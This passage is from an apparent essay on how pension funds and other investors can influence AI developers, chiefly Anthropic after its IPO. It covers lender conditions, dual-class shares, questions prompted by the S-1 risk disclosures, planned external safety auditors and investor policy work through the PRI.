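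Investors usually have most influence over a company when it needs their money, and Anthropic won't need it for a while. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and a simultaneous private share sale. But Mowshowitz estimates that it has about $800 billion of computing commitments, so it may have to borrow later. Pension funds and insurers will be among the likely lenders, and lenders can write conditions into a loan, such as prompt notice of serious safety incidents.

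Refusing to buy shares with limited voting rights would be costly. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with that structure have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. OpenAI was still private in late 2026, and investors have no influence over a developer they can't invest in.

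### What investors could ask to see

Investors can still ask for information. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of its filing to risks. The company acknowledged that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

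The filing is unusually frank about what could go wrong, but disclosing risks also protects a company from lawsuits, which encourages lawyers to list every danger without estimating any of them. Investors can use the disclosures as a starting point for more specific questions.

| What Anthropic disclosed | What an investor could ask next |
|---|---|
| It delayed training to protect model weights | What did the delay cost, and what would justify another? |
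| Its ability to measure whether models are aligned may decline | Which tests no longer work, and what has replaced them? |
| Its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its safety research | How much of that work do people check, and what errors have they found? |
| The insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe | How much cover does the company have, and what does it exclude? |

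A securities filing has an advantage over a company's blog because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it, and the company must keep it up to date during a flotation. Anthropic warned in its first amended filing that it "may imminently meet" a safety threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model and the disclosure covers the company's overall progress, but an investor who read only one would be misled.

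Investors should ask every developer the same questions. If they sell the shares of whichever company discloses the most, the others will have a reason to disclose less.

Outside auditors could check the answers, including details too sensitive to publish. Members of President Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The six companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The underlying accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

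The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before they have agreed on the standards. An auditor that depends on a developer's fees may also hesitate to criticise that developer. Investors could ask who can dismiss the auditor, which systems it may inspect and whether shareholders will see its conclusions. They could also ask to vote on the appointment, as Meta's shareholders do each year for the company's financial auditor.

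### Policy work

A law can bind private developers and founder-controlled companies that shareholders can't influence. It also stops a careful developer from losing customers to a careless one. Policy work therefore suits a universal owner better than most shareholder votes do, and Gosling considers it among the actions best supported by evidence.

Investors have taken little part in AI policy so far. Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work for the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), found the investment industry largely absent from the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in 2026. Policymakers there wanted better evidence about AI's risks. Investors could supply some of it, because they see losses across many companies and countries. The PRI is bringing its members together to share such evidence and is exploring how to support them in policy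 work.

In a poll at a PRI event in London, 66% of respondents thought AI had at least as much potential as climate change to cause losses over the next five years. The poll shows that these investors, who had chosen to attend a conference on responsible investment, take AI seriously. But most damage from climate change will come after those five years, so losses from AI could be fairly small and still match those from climate change over that period.

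For busy trustees, Thakar, in *The next systemic risk?*, suggests five steps on behalf of the British pension consultancy LCP:

- add AI to the fund's risk register
- ask investment managers how they handle AI risks
- make AI a stewardship priority
- get training
- join other investors where resources allow

These steps are cheap and a reasonable start, but most of them only improve the fund's own knowledge. Joining with other investors is the step most likely to affect AI developers or governments.

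In May 2026, Lukomnik discussed stronger measures with European investors. These included writing policy work into asset managers' contracts, because the managers' executives resist work that the contracts don't mention, and having pension funds hire lobbyists. Ten funds paying $500,000 a year each could employ a small team, but Meta alone spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Pension funds that own Meta's shares bear part of that cost. Gosling suggests that investors press companies to make their lobbying consistent with their public positions, which would cost a fund much less than lobbying against a company it partly owns.
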